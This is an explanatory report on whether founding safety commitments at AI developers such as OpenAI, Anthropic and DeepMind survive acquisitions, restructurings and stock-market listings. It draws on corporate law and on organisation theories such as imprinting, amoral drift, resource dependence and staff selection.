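# Whether AI developers' founding safety commitments survive acquisitions and restructuring

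## Safety commitments and the events that can change them

A founding safety commitment is a promise about safe development or use that an organisation made at its founding, or as a condition of its first sale or restructuring. Several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021 as a company with a duty to weigh the public benefit. DeepMind, a London laboratory, attached safety conditions to its sale to Google in 2014.

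Google's purchase of DeepMind was a change of control, an event that gives new people the power to appoint an organisation's directors or direct its work. OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 and Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 were restructurings, which change an organisation's legal form or share structure and may or may not bring in a new controlling owner. How well a promise survives these events depends partly on where it is written down, because that determines who can change it and who can go to court over it.

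### Where an organisation keeps its commitment

A mission statement is the least binding place for a safety commitment. Management can usually reword it at will, and the old wording gives nobody grounds to sue. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* points out that the motto had no legal force. Critics accuse the company of abandoning it.

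A corporate charter (called a certificate of incorporation in Delaware, where most of these companies are incorporated) is harder to alter because the board and the stockholders must normally both approve an amendment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives the purpose in its charter as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Stockholders with a large enough holding can sue if the directors neglect this purpose.

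Many developers also publish policies, usually a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches them. A developer can rewrite its own policy, and outsiders can enforce it only where a statute, a contract or a corporate charter makes it binding. The OpenAI Charter, for example, is despite its name a statement of principles on the company's website. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's original plans, this promise does not legally bind the company because OpenAI left it out of its certificate of incorporation.

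Some commitments give powers to a committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, oversees safety decisions and can require the company to delay or halt a model's release, even when the model's measured risks fall within the company's own thresholds. The nonprofit must warn California's Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority. Because the committee's members are directors of a charity, the Attorney General could in principle also intervene if they approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes a safety and risk committee at Anthropic, but that committee belongs to the company's own board, which can ordinarily restructure or dissolve it.

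A contract gives another party a say in whether a commitment can change. OpenAI's promises about its nonprofit's powers appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which ends only if both sides agree in writing and which either side can take to the Superior Court in San Francisco. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reports that Delaware's Attorney General obtained similar commitments before she would drop any objection to the recapitalization. Any conditions of sale agreed with a buyer, including DeepMind's, have a weakness that these agreements lack, because one company controls both parties once the buyer owns the seller. Unless the founders signed in their own names or an outside body has rights under the contract, nobody independent is left to object if the conditions are broken.

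Safety commitments also rest on the beliefs of founders and staff. On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. No court can hold him to the conviction behind that promise, and the company loses that conviction when he leaves unless the organisation has absorbed it. Theorists who write about imprinting, the process by which an organisation takes on and keeps features of its early surroundings, think organisations often absorb such convictions.

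### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with loyalty and care for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary American company, the beneficiaries are the stockholders, and the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) describes the traditional rule as a duty to maximise stockholder value. This rule constrains directors most when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by rejecting it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

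A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires them to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The statute does not rank these interests. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that a sensible person could approve. A PBC's board may therefore reject a high acquisition offer on safety grounds, but it may also lawfully accept the offer.

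Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the stated benefit, and only stockholders can sue over how directors balance that benefit against other interests. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. OpenAI's figures at its recapitalisation imply a value of about $500 billion, so plaintiffs there would have needed about $10 billion of stock. OpenAI has not listed, but The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that he thought it would be ready in 2027. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Listing therefore lets many more investors sue, but because they can enforce only a balance, they could as easily complain that the board gave safety too much weight as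 too little.

A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. It does not have to share the report with anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to its mission and the public it serves, and a state Attorney General supervises them. OpenAI now has both kinds of board, with a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controlling a PBC called OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain had warned during the negotiations that the PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's charter gave them one. The final charter does so for safety and security issues, on which the directors may consider only the mission. On everything else, including lobbying, they balance the mission with other interests, including stockholders'. At the time of the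 recapitalisation, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so mostly the same people had different duties on each board.

### The events

| Event | What happens | Who appoints the directors afterwards | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | A buyer purchases the company's voting shares | The buyer | Google and DeepMind, 2014 |
| Merger | Two companies combine | Whoever holds the votes in the combined company | xAI and the social network X, both under Elon Musk, 2025 |
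| Licence-and-hire deal | A large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company | The same people as before, in a company that has lost its leaders | Microsoft and Inflection AI, 2024 |
| Conversion from nonprofit to for-profit | A charity's business passes to a company with stockholders | The stockholders, unless the charity keeps special rights | OpenAI's plan of December 2024, which it later dropped |
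| Recapitalisation | A company exchanges its existing ownership claims for new ones | Whoever the terms of the new shares name | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| Stock-market listing | The public can buy shares on an exchange | Stockholders by vote, subject to any special classes of share | Anthropic, November 2026 |

A merger does not always bring in a new controller, as the xAI example shows. But the surviving company's charter governs afterward, so a promise found only in the other company's charter may lapse. Delaware law bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation. A charity that wants outside shareholders therefore has to find another way to bring them in, and attorneys general have a chance to set terms.

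Licence-and-hire deals are hard to classify because they leave the start-up's commitment formally unchanged. The start-up keeps its charter and its board keeps its powers, but the people who would have carried out the commitment now work on another firm's models, under that firm's rules.

Anthropic's listing, which raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), shows how much the details of a share structure matter. Before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), common stockholders filled two of the seven board seats, investors with voting preferred shares filled one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, had the right to fill four. The trust keeps its four seats, and the general vote now decides the other three. The co-founders hold a single share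 with 50.1% of that vote. Public shareholders have one vote per share and cannot outvote the trust or the co-founders.

### Equity and control

In a simple company, each share carries both equity, which is a claim on the company's value, and control, which is the power to choose its directors and approve its largest decisions. A buyer of 51% of the shares can therefore choose the board. Companies can separate equity from control by issuing classes of shares with different rights, and the AI developers have done this on a very large scale.

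When OpenAI's recapitalisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Despite its slightly larger stake, Microsoft had no right to appoint a director. The Foundation appoints all the directors through a special class of stock, and OpenAI Group needs its written approval to change the stated mission or agree to a sale of the company. Directors can be removed by the Foundation or by a two-thirds vote of stockholders, though the other stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On the closing figures, removing directors against the Foundation's wishes would require the votes of about nine-tenths of the shares it doesn't hold, and the Foundation would then choose the replacements.

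Anthropic has gone further in separating money from votes. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports, but the class of stock that Anthropic reserves for such partners has no general vote. The trust that fills a majority of the board has no economic rights. At first, it could choose one of five directors, rising to three with time or fundraising, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A PBC's legal form gives directors little accountability or incentive to strike the balance properly, and Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that directors needed both when the stakes for the outside world were high.

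People disagree about whether a controller should hold equity. OpenAI says the Foundation's stake ties the charity's resources to the company's growth. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to further shares, that pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain objects that this rewards speed and could bias the SSC's judgement about releases.

Control over an AI developer depends on more than who appoints its directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's co-founders and employees together can overrule its trust. The trust also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and must act through the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Investors can also press for change without voting. OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round of late 2024 came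 on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional form with uncapped returns for shareholders, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*.

### Words, powers and conduct

Asking whether a commitment survived means asking about three things that can persist separately: its wording, the powers that enforce it, and the conduct it was meant to secure.

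The wording of a commitment is the easiest part to check, by comparing dated versions of the same document. Fortune (2026) reported that Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, took a change in OpenAI's mission statement as evidence that the company was forgoing safety for profit. Under the memorandum with California, however, the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation was to stay as it was at the recapitalisation. A company can state its mission in several documents, and a change in the wording of one does not by itself show how the company tests or releases models.

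Evidence of formal powers comes from charters, share terms and contracts, which set out who appoints, who can veto and who must receive notice. Some of this evidence is not public. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 resolution that gives the SSC its authority, and loops could find no public copy of the trust agreement in October 2026, shortly before Anthropic's filing. A formal power may also go unused. A committee that has never halted a release may have had no reason to, or its members may have lacked the staff or the will. Its budget, access to information and independence from management help distinguish these explanations.

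A safety commitment can also remain in writing after a power to enforce it disappears. Anthropic's filing provides for the possibility that someone with no obligation to its mission acquires the trust's special share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, The Standard reports, but the trustees who could replace directors for ignoring those provisions would be gone.

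A safety promise is meant to govern a developer's conduct, which is also the hardest thing to observe. Evidence of it includes delayed or cancelled releases, the resources a developer gives to safety testing, and its handling of incidents. Company reports may also help. OpenAI has agreed to publish one at least annually on progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain (2026) lists what the report should contain for outsiders to judge it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. On that view, a safety measure that also helps sales is weak evidence, much weaker than a release the developer held back at a visible loss. Amodei's listing-day promise will count as conduct only once Anthropic has kept it at a loss.

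### The comparison problem

When a developer's safety commitments weaken after a sale, the sale may not be the cause. Commitments also weaken at companies that nobody has bought, and critics say this happened with Google's motto, although no outside buyer took control of Google. Competition can put the same pressure on every developer, whoever owns it. Kreps, for example, asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their guardrails as Chinese open-source models gain ground. The drift from safety commitments can also come first and lead to the sale, because a laboratory that already wants to grow faster needs more capital and may sell or restructure to get it.

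The usual remedy is to compare changes rather than levels. On a hypothetical ten-point scale for the strength of a commitment, an acquired developer might fall from 8 to 5 while a similar developer that stays independent falls from 8 to 6 over the same years. The estimated effect of the acquisition is then one point, because the acquired developer lost three points and would probably have lost two anyway. This estimate depends on the assumption that, without the acquisition, both developers' scores would have changed by the same amount.

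Among AI developers, it is hard to separate the effect of a new owner from everything else that happens to a company as it ages. There are only a handful of large developers, no two have the same structure, and each reacts to what the others release. Listed public benefit corporations are scarce in any industry, and existing ones, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Samples large enough to isolate the effect of a new owner have to come from outside AI.

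## What organisation theory predicts

Research on organisations outside AI offers several explanations for why an organisation keeps or loses what its founders established. Imprinting theory mainly explains why it is kept. The main explanations for why it is lost are amoral drift, in which market pressure gradually weakens a company's social aims; resource dependence, in which whoever supplies the resources a company needs gains influence over it; and staff selection, in which the people who believe in the mission leave. These theories predict different outcomes when an AI developer changes its owner or legal form.

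### How imprinting works

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe introduced the idea in his 1965 essay *Social structure and organizations*. He noticed that organisations founded in the same period tend to resemble one another and that the resemblance can last for generations, and he offered three possible reasons. The founding form may still be the most efficient one. Habit, vested interests and ideology may protect it. Or the organisation may face so little competition that an outdated form does it no harm. AI developers face too much competition for the third reason to preserve a costly safety commitment, so the commitment has to be useful to the company or have people who protect it.

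Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave imprinting theory its usual definition in a 2013 review, which Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016) discuss in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*. An organisation is open to imprinting during short periods of transition, called sensitive periods. Founding is the main one, because a new organisation has no routines of its own and must borrow them. During a sensitive period, the organisation takes on features that reflect prominent parts of its surroundings, such as the laws, sources of money and professional habits its founders know. These features persist after the period ends, even as the surroundings change.

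A feature that lasts only because it still suits the company's circumstances is not an imprint. OpenAI, for example, initially relied on donations, and its certificate of incorporation said it would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Both features suited a small research laboratory in 2015, so nobody could tell whether they were imprints until the company needed billions of dollars.

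Two forces keep an imprint in place. Inertia makes change difficult because staff have learned one way of working, contracts and equipment fit it, and some managers owe their positions to it. Through institutionalisation, people come to value a practice for its own sake, or stop imagining an alternative, so nobody needs to argue for it.

The German optics maker Zeiss is an unusually clear example of a lasting founders' imprint. Carl Zeiss, who opened his workshop in Jena in 1846, and the physicist Ernst Abbe, who joined him in 1866, insisted on high precision and on designing microscopes from scientific principles instead of by trial and error. They established these habits through early decisions, teaching, personal example and written rules. At the end of the Second World War the firm lost its patent documents, technical drawings and many of its employees, and it split into an eastern and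 a western company. The western company still rebuilt parts of the old organisation for precision work and scientific design. Its first staff were 77 of the firm's most important people, whom the American army had moved west before Soviet forces took over Jena. The imprint therefore survived the loss of the firm's documents, but with a core of experienced people there to pass it on.

Zeiss's employees also practised precision every working day, but many safety commitments are not practised daily. OpenAI's promise to help a rival that is closer to AGI may apply once or never. Staff cannot form a habit around it, so inertia and institutionalisation can do little to preserve it. They can repeat a routine for testing each new model before release, and teach it to newcomers. If imprinting theory applies to AI developers at all, it should apply better to their testing routines than to their promises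 about the last stage before AGI.

### How imprinting differs from path dependence

Path dependence also explains why early events have lasting effects, and people often confuse the two explanations. In a path-dependent process, an early and perhaps accidental choice leads to others in the same direction because each step makes the next more rewarding. The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example. As more typists learned the layout, manufacturers had more reason to use it, which gave new typists more reason to learn it.

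An imprint forms under the conditions of a particular short period and can last without any growing reward. Path dependence relies on such a reward. For example, a developer's reputation for caution may attract cautious customers, whose money pays for more safety work, which improves the reputation. A commitment sustained this way should end when caution stops attracting customers, whereas an imprinted commitment should last for some time at a loss. An observer therefore can't distinguish the two while caution is profitable.

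### Acquisitions and listings as new sensitive periods

Marquis and Tilcsik define sensitive periods as times of transition, so an organisation can have several. A merger or stock-market listing may open a new one, because people expect change, old routines stop fitting, and new owners or advisers bring their own. Imprinting theory therefore predicts that imprints persist between such events and that new ones form during them. A founding commitment might survive ten years of commercial pressure and then change within months of a sale.

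The people around an organisation during a new sensitive period influence what it absorbs. When OpenAI recapitalised in October 2025, they included investors and two state attorneys general who were negotiating over the nonprofit's powers. On this theory, the safety terms the attorneys general obtained are a new imprint, and OpenAI should find them hard to change in the quieter years that follow. When Anthropic listed, by contrast, it was surrounded by bankers, public investors and securities rules.

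The theory is hard to refute if applied loosely, because its users can call a commitment that lasts an imprint, and can say that a commitment that disappears after a sale was replaced by a new imprint. Favero and colleagues complain that much of the literature assumes that imprinting is at work instead of explaining it. A fair test would fix the dates of the sensitive periods in advance and then check when commitments changed. If the changes cluster around sales, listings and leadership changes, that would support the theory. Steady weakening of commitments in years without such events would count against it.

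The founding period is harder to date for a young company. DeepMind was about four years old when Google bought it, so its founding period may not have ended. If so, Google's ownership was one of the conditions that formed the laboratory, and comparing DeepMind before and after the sale would not show what happens to an imprint that is already established.

### What happens to an imprint over time

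Later work no longer assumes that an organisation carries a single, permanent imprint. Drawing on two literature reviews, Favero and colleagues write that an imprint can persist, perhaps with a new function, or grow stronger as the organisation learns from it or commits itself more deeply. It can also decay after poor performance or a change of management, or combine with later imprints into something that neither period would have produced alone.

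A change of function is the easiest of these to miss, because the wording may stay the same. *Imprinting beyond the founding phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020) is an ethnography, based on close observation, of a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. Its members kept the founders' imprint going from below, and people who wanted changes gave them legitimacy by tying them to that imprint. This produced a layered imprint, which the researchers call "sedimented". The original layer remained, but its function and expression had changed.

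An AI developer could similarly keep a sentence about benefiting all of humanity, citing it first as a reason to hold a model back and later as a reason to release one quickly so that more people benefit, without anyone rejecting the founding mission. De Cuyper and colleagues show that this can happen, but they studied only one venture, which had changed leaders. Their work doesn't establish how often it happens or whether a corporate buyer would act as the new leaders did.

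Organisations can also put imprinted abilities to new uses. In *Acquisitions as exaptation*, Marquis and Huang (2010) studied American commercial banks. Before deregulation in 1978, banks could do business only in their own state, and only some states let them open branches, according to a summary of the research by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). Banks that started where branching was legal learned to manage scattered offices and later used this ability to absorb other banks. Marquis and Huang call this exaptation, a term from biology for the use of a trait for something other than its original purpose. In an earlier version of the work, *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, Marquis found that banks from branching states were more likely to make acquisitions, even after he controlled for present-day conditions.

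The bank studies are good evidence that founding conditions affect organisations for decades, but weaker evidence that a founding purpose survives, because the lawmakers who allowed banks to open branches were not trying to create banks that would buy others. Similarly, an AI laboratory might build a skilled team to find dangerous capabilities and later use it mainly to reassure corporate customers. The team, its methods and its budget would persist, so an outsider who counted safety staff would see no change.

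### The founder's part

In a 2007 study of the seventeenth-century founding of the Paris Opera, Victoria Johnson disputed the idea, suggested by the word "imprinting", that surroundings shape a passive organisation. In her account, as summarised by Favero and colleagues, the founder selected and combined elements of his surroundings, while powerful people helped with some choices and obstructed others. Critics replied that she had applied modern ideas, such as stakeholder power, to a period in which their meaning is doubtful. But her general point explains why two companies founded in the same city in the same decade can differ so much.

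Founders also bring habits from earlier jobs. Lee and Battilana gathered data on more than 700 founders of social ventures. Some had combined their social aim with commercial methods, which Lee and Battilana traced to imprints from the founders' past work environments. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so their company may carry an imprint older than the company itself.

Under Johnson's argument, the founders of an AI developer may select several aims at once. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic as having mixed social and commercial motives, and asks whether OpenAI's founders were ever fully committed to safe development. If the founders imprinted both an ambition to be first to build AGI and a duty to build it safely, both could persist, but the organisation would act on the ambition far more often day to day. A later weakening of safety would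 then be consistent with part of what the founders imprinted.

Favero and colleagues cite work by Warren Boeker, who found that the persistence of a firm's first strategy depended partly on how much of the firm its founding managers still owned. They also cite a study by Teresa Nelson, who found that founders had more influence after a firm went public if they stayed on as chief executive. Amodei still runs Anthropic, so the company fits the group in which Nelson found more founder influence. But her result may simply reflect founders still giving the orders, without their organisations having absorbed their principles.

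### Amoral drift

The economists Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, explain how a company can lose its social aims even if most of its shareholders share them. In their model a founder sells her whole stake in a listing, and a new board then chooses between a clean action and a dirty one. The dirty action earns more profit but does damage *d* to other people. Each shareholder puts some weight on the social good, written λ and lying between 0 and 1, but only when he feels responsible for the choice. If his vote would settle the matter, he prefers the clean action when

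profit if clean > profit if dirty − λ × *d*

Suppose the clean action earns 80, the dirty action earns 100, and the damage is 50. The clean action is better for society, because the dirty action is worth only 50 after subtracting the damage. A shareholder will vote for the clean action if λ, the weight he puts on the damage, is above 0.4, since 0.4 times 50 equals the extra profit of 20. The same shareholder will hold shares in a dirty company, and pay full price for them, if he had no part in making it dirty.

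Shareholders may sell to a bidder even if they object morally to the bidder's plans. Suppose a company's shares are worth 80. A bidder who plans to switch to a dirty but more profitable strategy can offer 90 for them and still gain 10. When thousands of people own the company, one small shareholder's decision to sell hardly affects whether the bid succeeds, so he feels little responsibility and takes the money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the dirty strategy themselves before a bidder arrives. Many directors also believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen even without the threat of a bid.

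This argument assumes that the dirty action is more profitable, which may not be true if an accident would drive away a developer's customers. It also depends on how shareholders reason. According to a ProMarket article on the model, companies drift if shareholders judge an act only by its consequences, unless something prevents hostile takeovers. A shareholder who followed Kant's rule, and acted only as he could want everyone to act, would decide whether to sell as if all the others would copy him. Real shareholders are sometimes willing to lose money. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales describe a sharp rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including cases where shareholders pressed companies to act in ways that might lower their market value.

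The assumption that a hostile bidder can win fits AI developers worst, because the share structures of Anthropic and OpenAI prevent it. If both companies still move away from their founding safety commitments, hostile takeovers will not be the reason. Their share structures are versions of the defences that Hart and Zingales recommend to a founder who wants her company to stay clean.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter proposes a different reason. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against ordinary shareholders while giving large equity stakes to "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers of computing power who can cripple the company by walking away. In the year or so to February 2024, when a sale let employees cash in shares, OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion. The chapter's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive,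 Sam Altman, then took him back within days after pressure from staff and Microsoft.

The chapter's explanation of why this happened is admittedly speculative. Employees who threatened to resign may have been protecting their shares, but they may equally have trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse. A better test would compare people with different financial stakes. According to the chapter, staff on plain salaries and suppliers paid in cash should prefer a steadier company because they share in its losses but not in its largest gains. If staff without equity press just as hard for fast releases, equity does not explain the pressure.

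Changes of ownership are another test, because they change what equity is worth to its holders. Staff of an acquired laboratory who receive shares in a huge parent company gain little from any one of their models, so they should exert less pressure while the parent exerts more. Lifting a cap on returns, as OpenAI's investors demanded in 2024, should increase the pressure. A stock market listing lets employees sell their shares, and those who sell have less reason to care about the share price.

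The chapter also considers whether a company could pay superstakeholders in other ways. It could tie share grants to safety targets, but the board would have to measure safety honestly, and such grants usually run for about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. It could also borrow money on terms that turn the debt into shares if the founders abandon the mission, but few investors want such debt. Research reviewed in the chapter on foundation-owned companies suggests that keeping a foundation's directors separate from the company's managers helps to protect the mission. OpenAI's two overlapping boards had little such separation at the recapitalisation.

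### Resource dependence

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an outsider, even one that owns no shares, gains influence over an organisation when it supplies something the organisation badly needs, can decide whether and how to supply it, and has few rivals who could supply it instead.

Computing power met all these conditions in OpenAI's early dealings with Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites an interview in which Altman said OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Observers believe that much of Microsoft's investment was credits for those servers. Amoral drift and resource dependence both identify Microsoft as a source of pressure on OpenAI, the first because of its equity and the second because of its computing power.Amoral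 drift therefore implies that a supplier who sells its shares should lose interest in pushing for profit, while resource dependence implies that it keeps its influence for as long as the laboratory needs its machines.

According to the theory, a share register shows less about who influences a company than it appears to. Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic, but that would limit them only if votes were their main source of influence. The theory also applies to things a company needs but cannot buy. Only the two attorneys general could agree not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, and the final terms gave something to them as well as to investors, roughly as the theory would predict for a company that depends on both investors and regulators.

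The theory explains who has influence but not what they want. A supplier may care more about safety than the laboratory does, for instance if an accident would damage the supplier's reputation. The laboratory's dependence would then strengthen its safety commitment. Supplier and laboratory also depend on each other. Microsoft's share price fell when news of Altman's dismissal broke, which suggests that investors thought Microsoft needed OpenAI. The weaker party may comply before anyone makes a threat, so this influence can leave no record. The most useful evidence comes from occasions when supplier and laboratory wanted different things and outsiders could see who gave way.

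An acquisition leaves the laboratory more dependent on the buyer than the buyer is on the laboratory, because the buyer now provides the money and usually the computing power. The laboratory's remaining source of leverage is its researchers, whom the buyer would struggle to replace. A recapitalisation or listing that brings in many new investors should make the laboratory less dependent on any single funder, but it does not relieve a shortage of chips or data centres.

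### Staff selection

An organisation can change its behaviour without anyone in it changing their mind. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that people are drawn to organisations that suit them, organisations choose people who fit, and those who fit badly leave. If a sale makes a laboratory less attractive to the people who care most about safety, departures and new hiring will gradually change its character.

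Staff turnover after a sale can quickly reduce the number of people committed to a laboratory's mission. Suppose a laboratory has 100 staff, 50 of them strongly committed to its mission. In the year after a sale, 15 of the committed staff (30%) and 5 of the others (10%) leave. The laboratory hires 20 replacements, 5 of whom are committed. It ends the year with 40 committed staff instead of 50, and the loss is worse if those who left ran the safety teams.

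Marquis and Lounsbury (2007), in *Vive La Résistance*, provide evidence that a takeover can lead people to pursue an organisation's mission elsewhere. When large national banks in the United States bought small local ones, the acquisitions led people to found new banks, especially where the buyer came from out of town and the community had many banking professionals. The researchers argue that these professionals wanted to preserve community banking against buyers who valued efficiency and geographic spread. However, they counted new banks, so their results do not show how the acquired banks behaved after people left. Some new banks might also have opened simply to win over customers annoyed by the takeover.

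Staff selection depends on committed people noticing a change, objecting to it, and having somewhere else to work. AI researchers have plenty of other employers to choose from, but unvested shares give them a reason to stay, and some may think they can do more good inside. Staff can also threaten to leave for reasons other than protecting safety commitments. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used such a threat to bring back the chief executive whom a safety-minded board had dismissed. The order of events is the best guide to whether departures caused a change in conduct. If conduct changes before the committed staff leave, their departure is a response to the change, though it may make the change worse.

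### Predictions

More than one of these processes can operate in the same company. For example, a supplier might press for a faster release, and the safety staff might then leave and take the founding habits with them. The predictions below assume that one process dominates.

| Account and event | Words | Powers | Conduct | Staff | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Imprinting:** acquisition | Stay, with the buyer's language added | The buyer's model of control replaces the founders' | Practised routines continue; new ones follow the buyer's habits | Long-serving staff teach newcomers the old routines | Daily safety routines vanish while the same people still work there |
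| **Imprinting:** recapitalisation | Stay | New powers reflect who was at the table, then hold firm | Little change unless leaders change | Little change | The new terms keep shifting in quiet years |
| **Imprinting:** listing | Stay, perhaps with a new meaning | Public-company controls sit on top of older ones | Changes cluster around the listing, then settle | Recruits bring habits from other listed companies | Conduct erodes steadily, with no cluster around the listing |
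| **Amoral drift:** acquisition | Stay while they cost nothing | Pass to the buyer or lapse | Profit wins when safety is costly | Pressure from staff eases if they hold the parent's shares | The buyer repeatedly accepts large losses for safety |
| **Amoral drift:** recapitalisation | Stay | Survive on paper, but directors rarely use them against equity holders | Releases speed up as stakes grow | Staff with equity press for growth | Staff with large stakes support a costly delay |
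| **Amoral drift:** listing | Stay, with more qualifications | Weaken where a takeover is possible | Drifts faster where a takeover is possible | Those who sell their shares press less for profit | Companies open to takeover drift no faster than protected ones |
| **Resource dependence:** acquisition | Last if they suit the buyer | Go to the buyer, which supplies money and computing power | The laboratory serves the buyer's needs | Researchers who are hard to replace can still bargain | A laboratory with no other funder blocks the buyer's product and prevails |
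| **Resource dependence:** recapitalisation | Reflect what investors and regulators require | Go to those whose money or consent the company needs | Moves towards the largest supplier's wishes | Scarce staff win better terms | A supplier with no rivals asks for changes and gets none |
| **Resource dependence:** listing | Address a wider group of investors | Single funders lose influence; computing suppliers keep theirs | Depends more on computing suppliers than on small shareholders | Scarce staff keep their influence | Conduct follows the share price when the company needs no new money |
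| **Staff selection:** acquisition | No direct effect | Remain, with fewer people willing to use them | Changes after departures | Committed staff leave first, some to found rivals | Conduct changes while the committed staff are still there |
| **Staff selection:** recapitalisation | No direct effect | As for an acquisition | Changes only if many leave | Committed staff leave if they see the deal as a breach | Committed staff leave no faster than others, yet conduct changes |
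| **Staff selection:** listing | No direct effect | As for an acquisition | Changes as new recruits replace early staff | More people leave once they can sell shares, whatever their views | Conduct holds after most of the committed staff have gone |

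## Large-sample studies of how long a firm's founding features last

The largest studies of founding features cover corporate culture, employment methods and staff turnover. They measure things that a safety commitment depends on, such as the values people express at work and how many early employees stay, but none measures a safety commitment itself.

### Corporate culture over two decades

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Set in Stone*, scored American listed companies yearly from 2002 to 2021 on innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. A machine-learning program built a dictionary of words associated with each value, and the researchers used it to score the question-and-answer part of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with financial analysts. A company's culture score is the sum of its five scores. The data contain 55,377 yearly scores for 6,917 companies.

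A high score means people on the call talk about these values a lot. Safety is not one of the five, and executives who often mention integrity may still cut a safety test. The score is therefore better evidence of what a company says than of what it does.

Li and colleagues sorted the companies into four equal groups by score each year and followed each group for ten years to see how long differences between companies last. The top group's average fell from 23.0 to 20.1, while the bottom group's rose from 8.8 to 12.0. The gap narrowed from 14.2 points to 8.1, so 57% of it remained after a decade. Most of the narrowing happened in the first few years, probably because an unusual year had put some companies in the top or bottom group.

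The researchers then used fixed effects to find where the variation comes from. A fixed effect is a constant that a statistical model estimates separately for each company. It captures everything about the company that stays the same throughout the data, measured or not. Suppose one company scores 19, 20 and 21 in three successive years and another scores 9, 10 and 11. Nearly all the variation is between the two companies, and fixed effects of 20 and 10 would capture it.

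Li and colleagues fitted a model with fixed effects for companies, chief executives and years, along with company characteristics such as size and debt. The model explained about three-quarters of the variation in culture scores. Company effects accounted for 86% of the explained part, chief executives for 13% and years for 1%. Most of the chief executives had led only one company, which makes it hard to tell a company's effect from its leader's, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 122 companies that had employed 117 chief executives who moved between them. In this sample, company effects accounted for 95% of the explained variation and chief executives for 1%.

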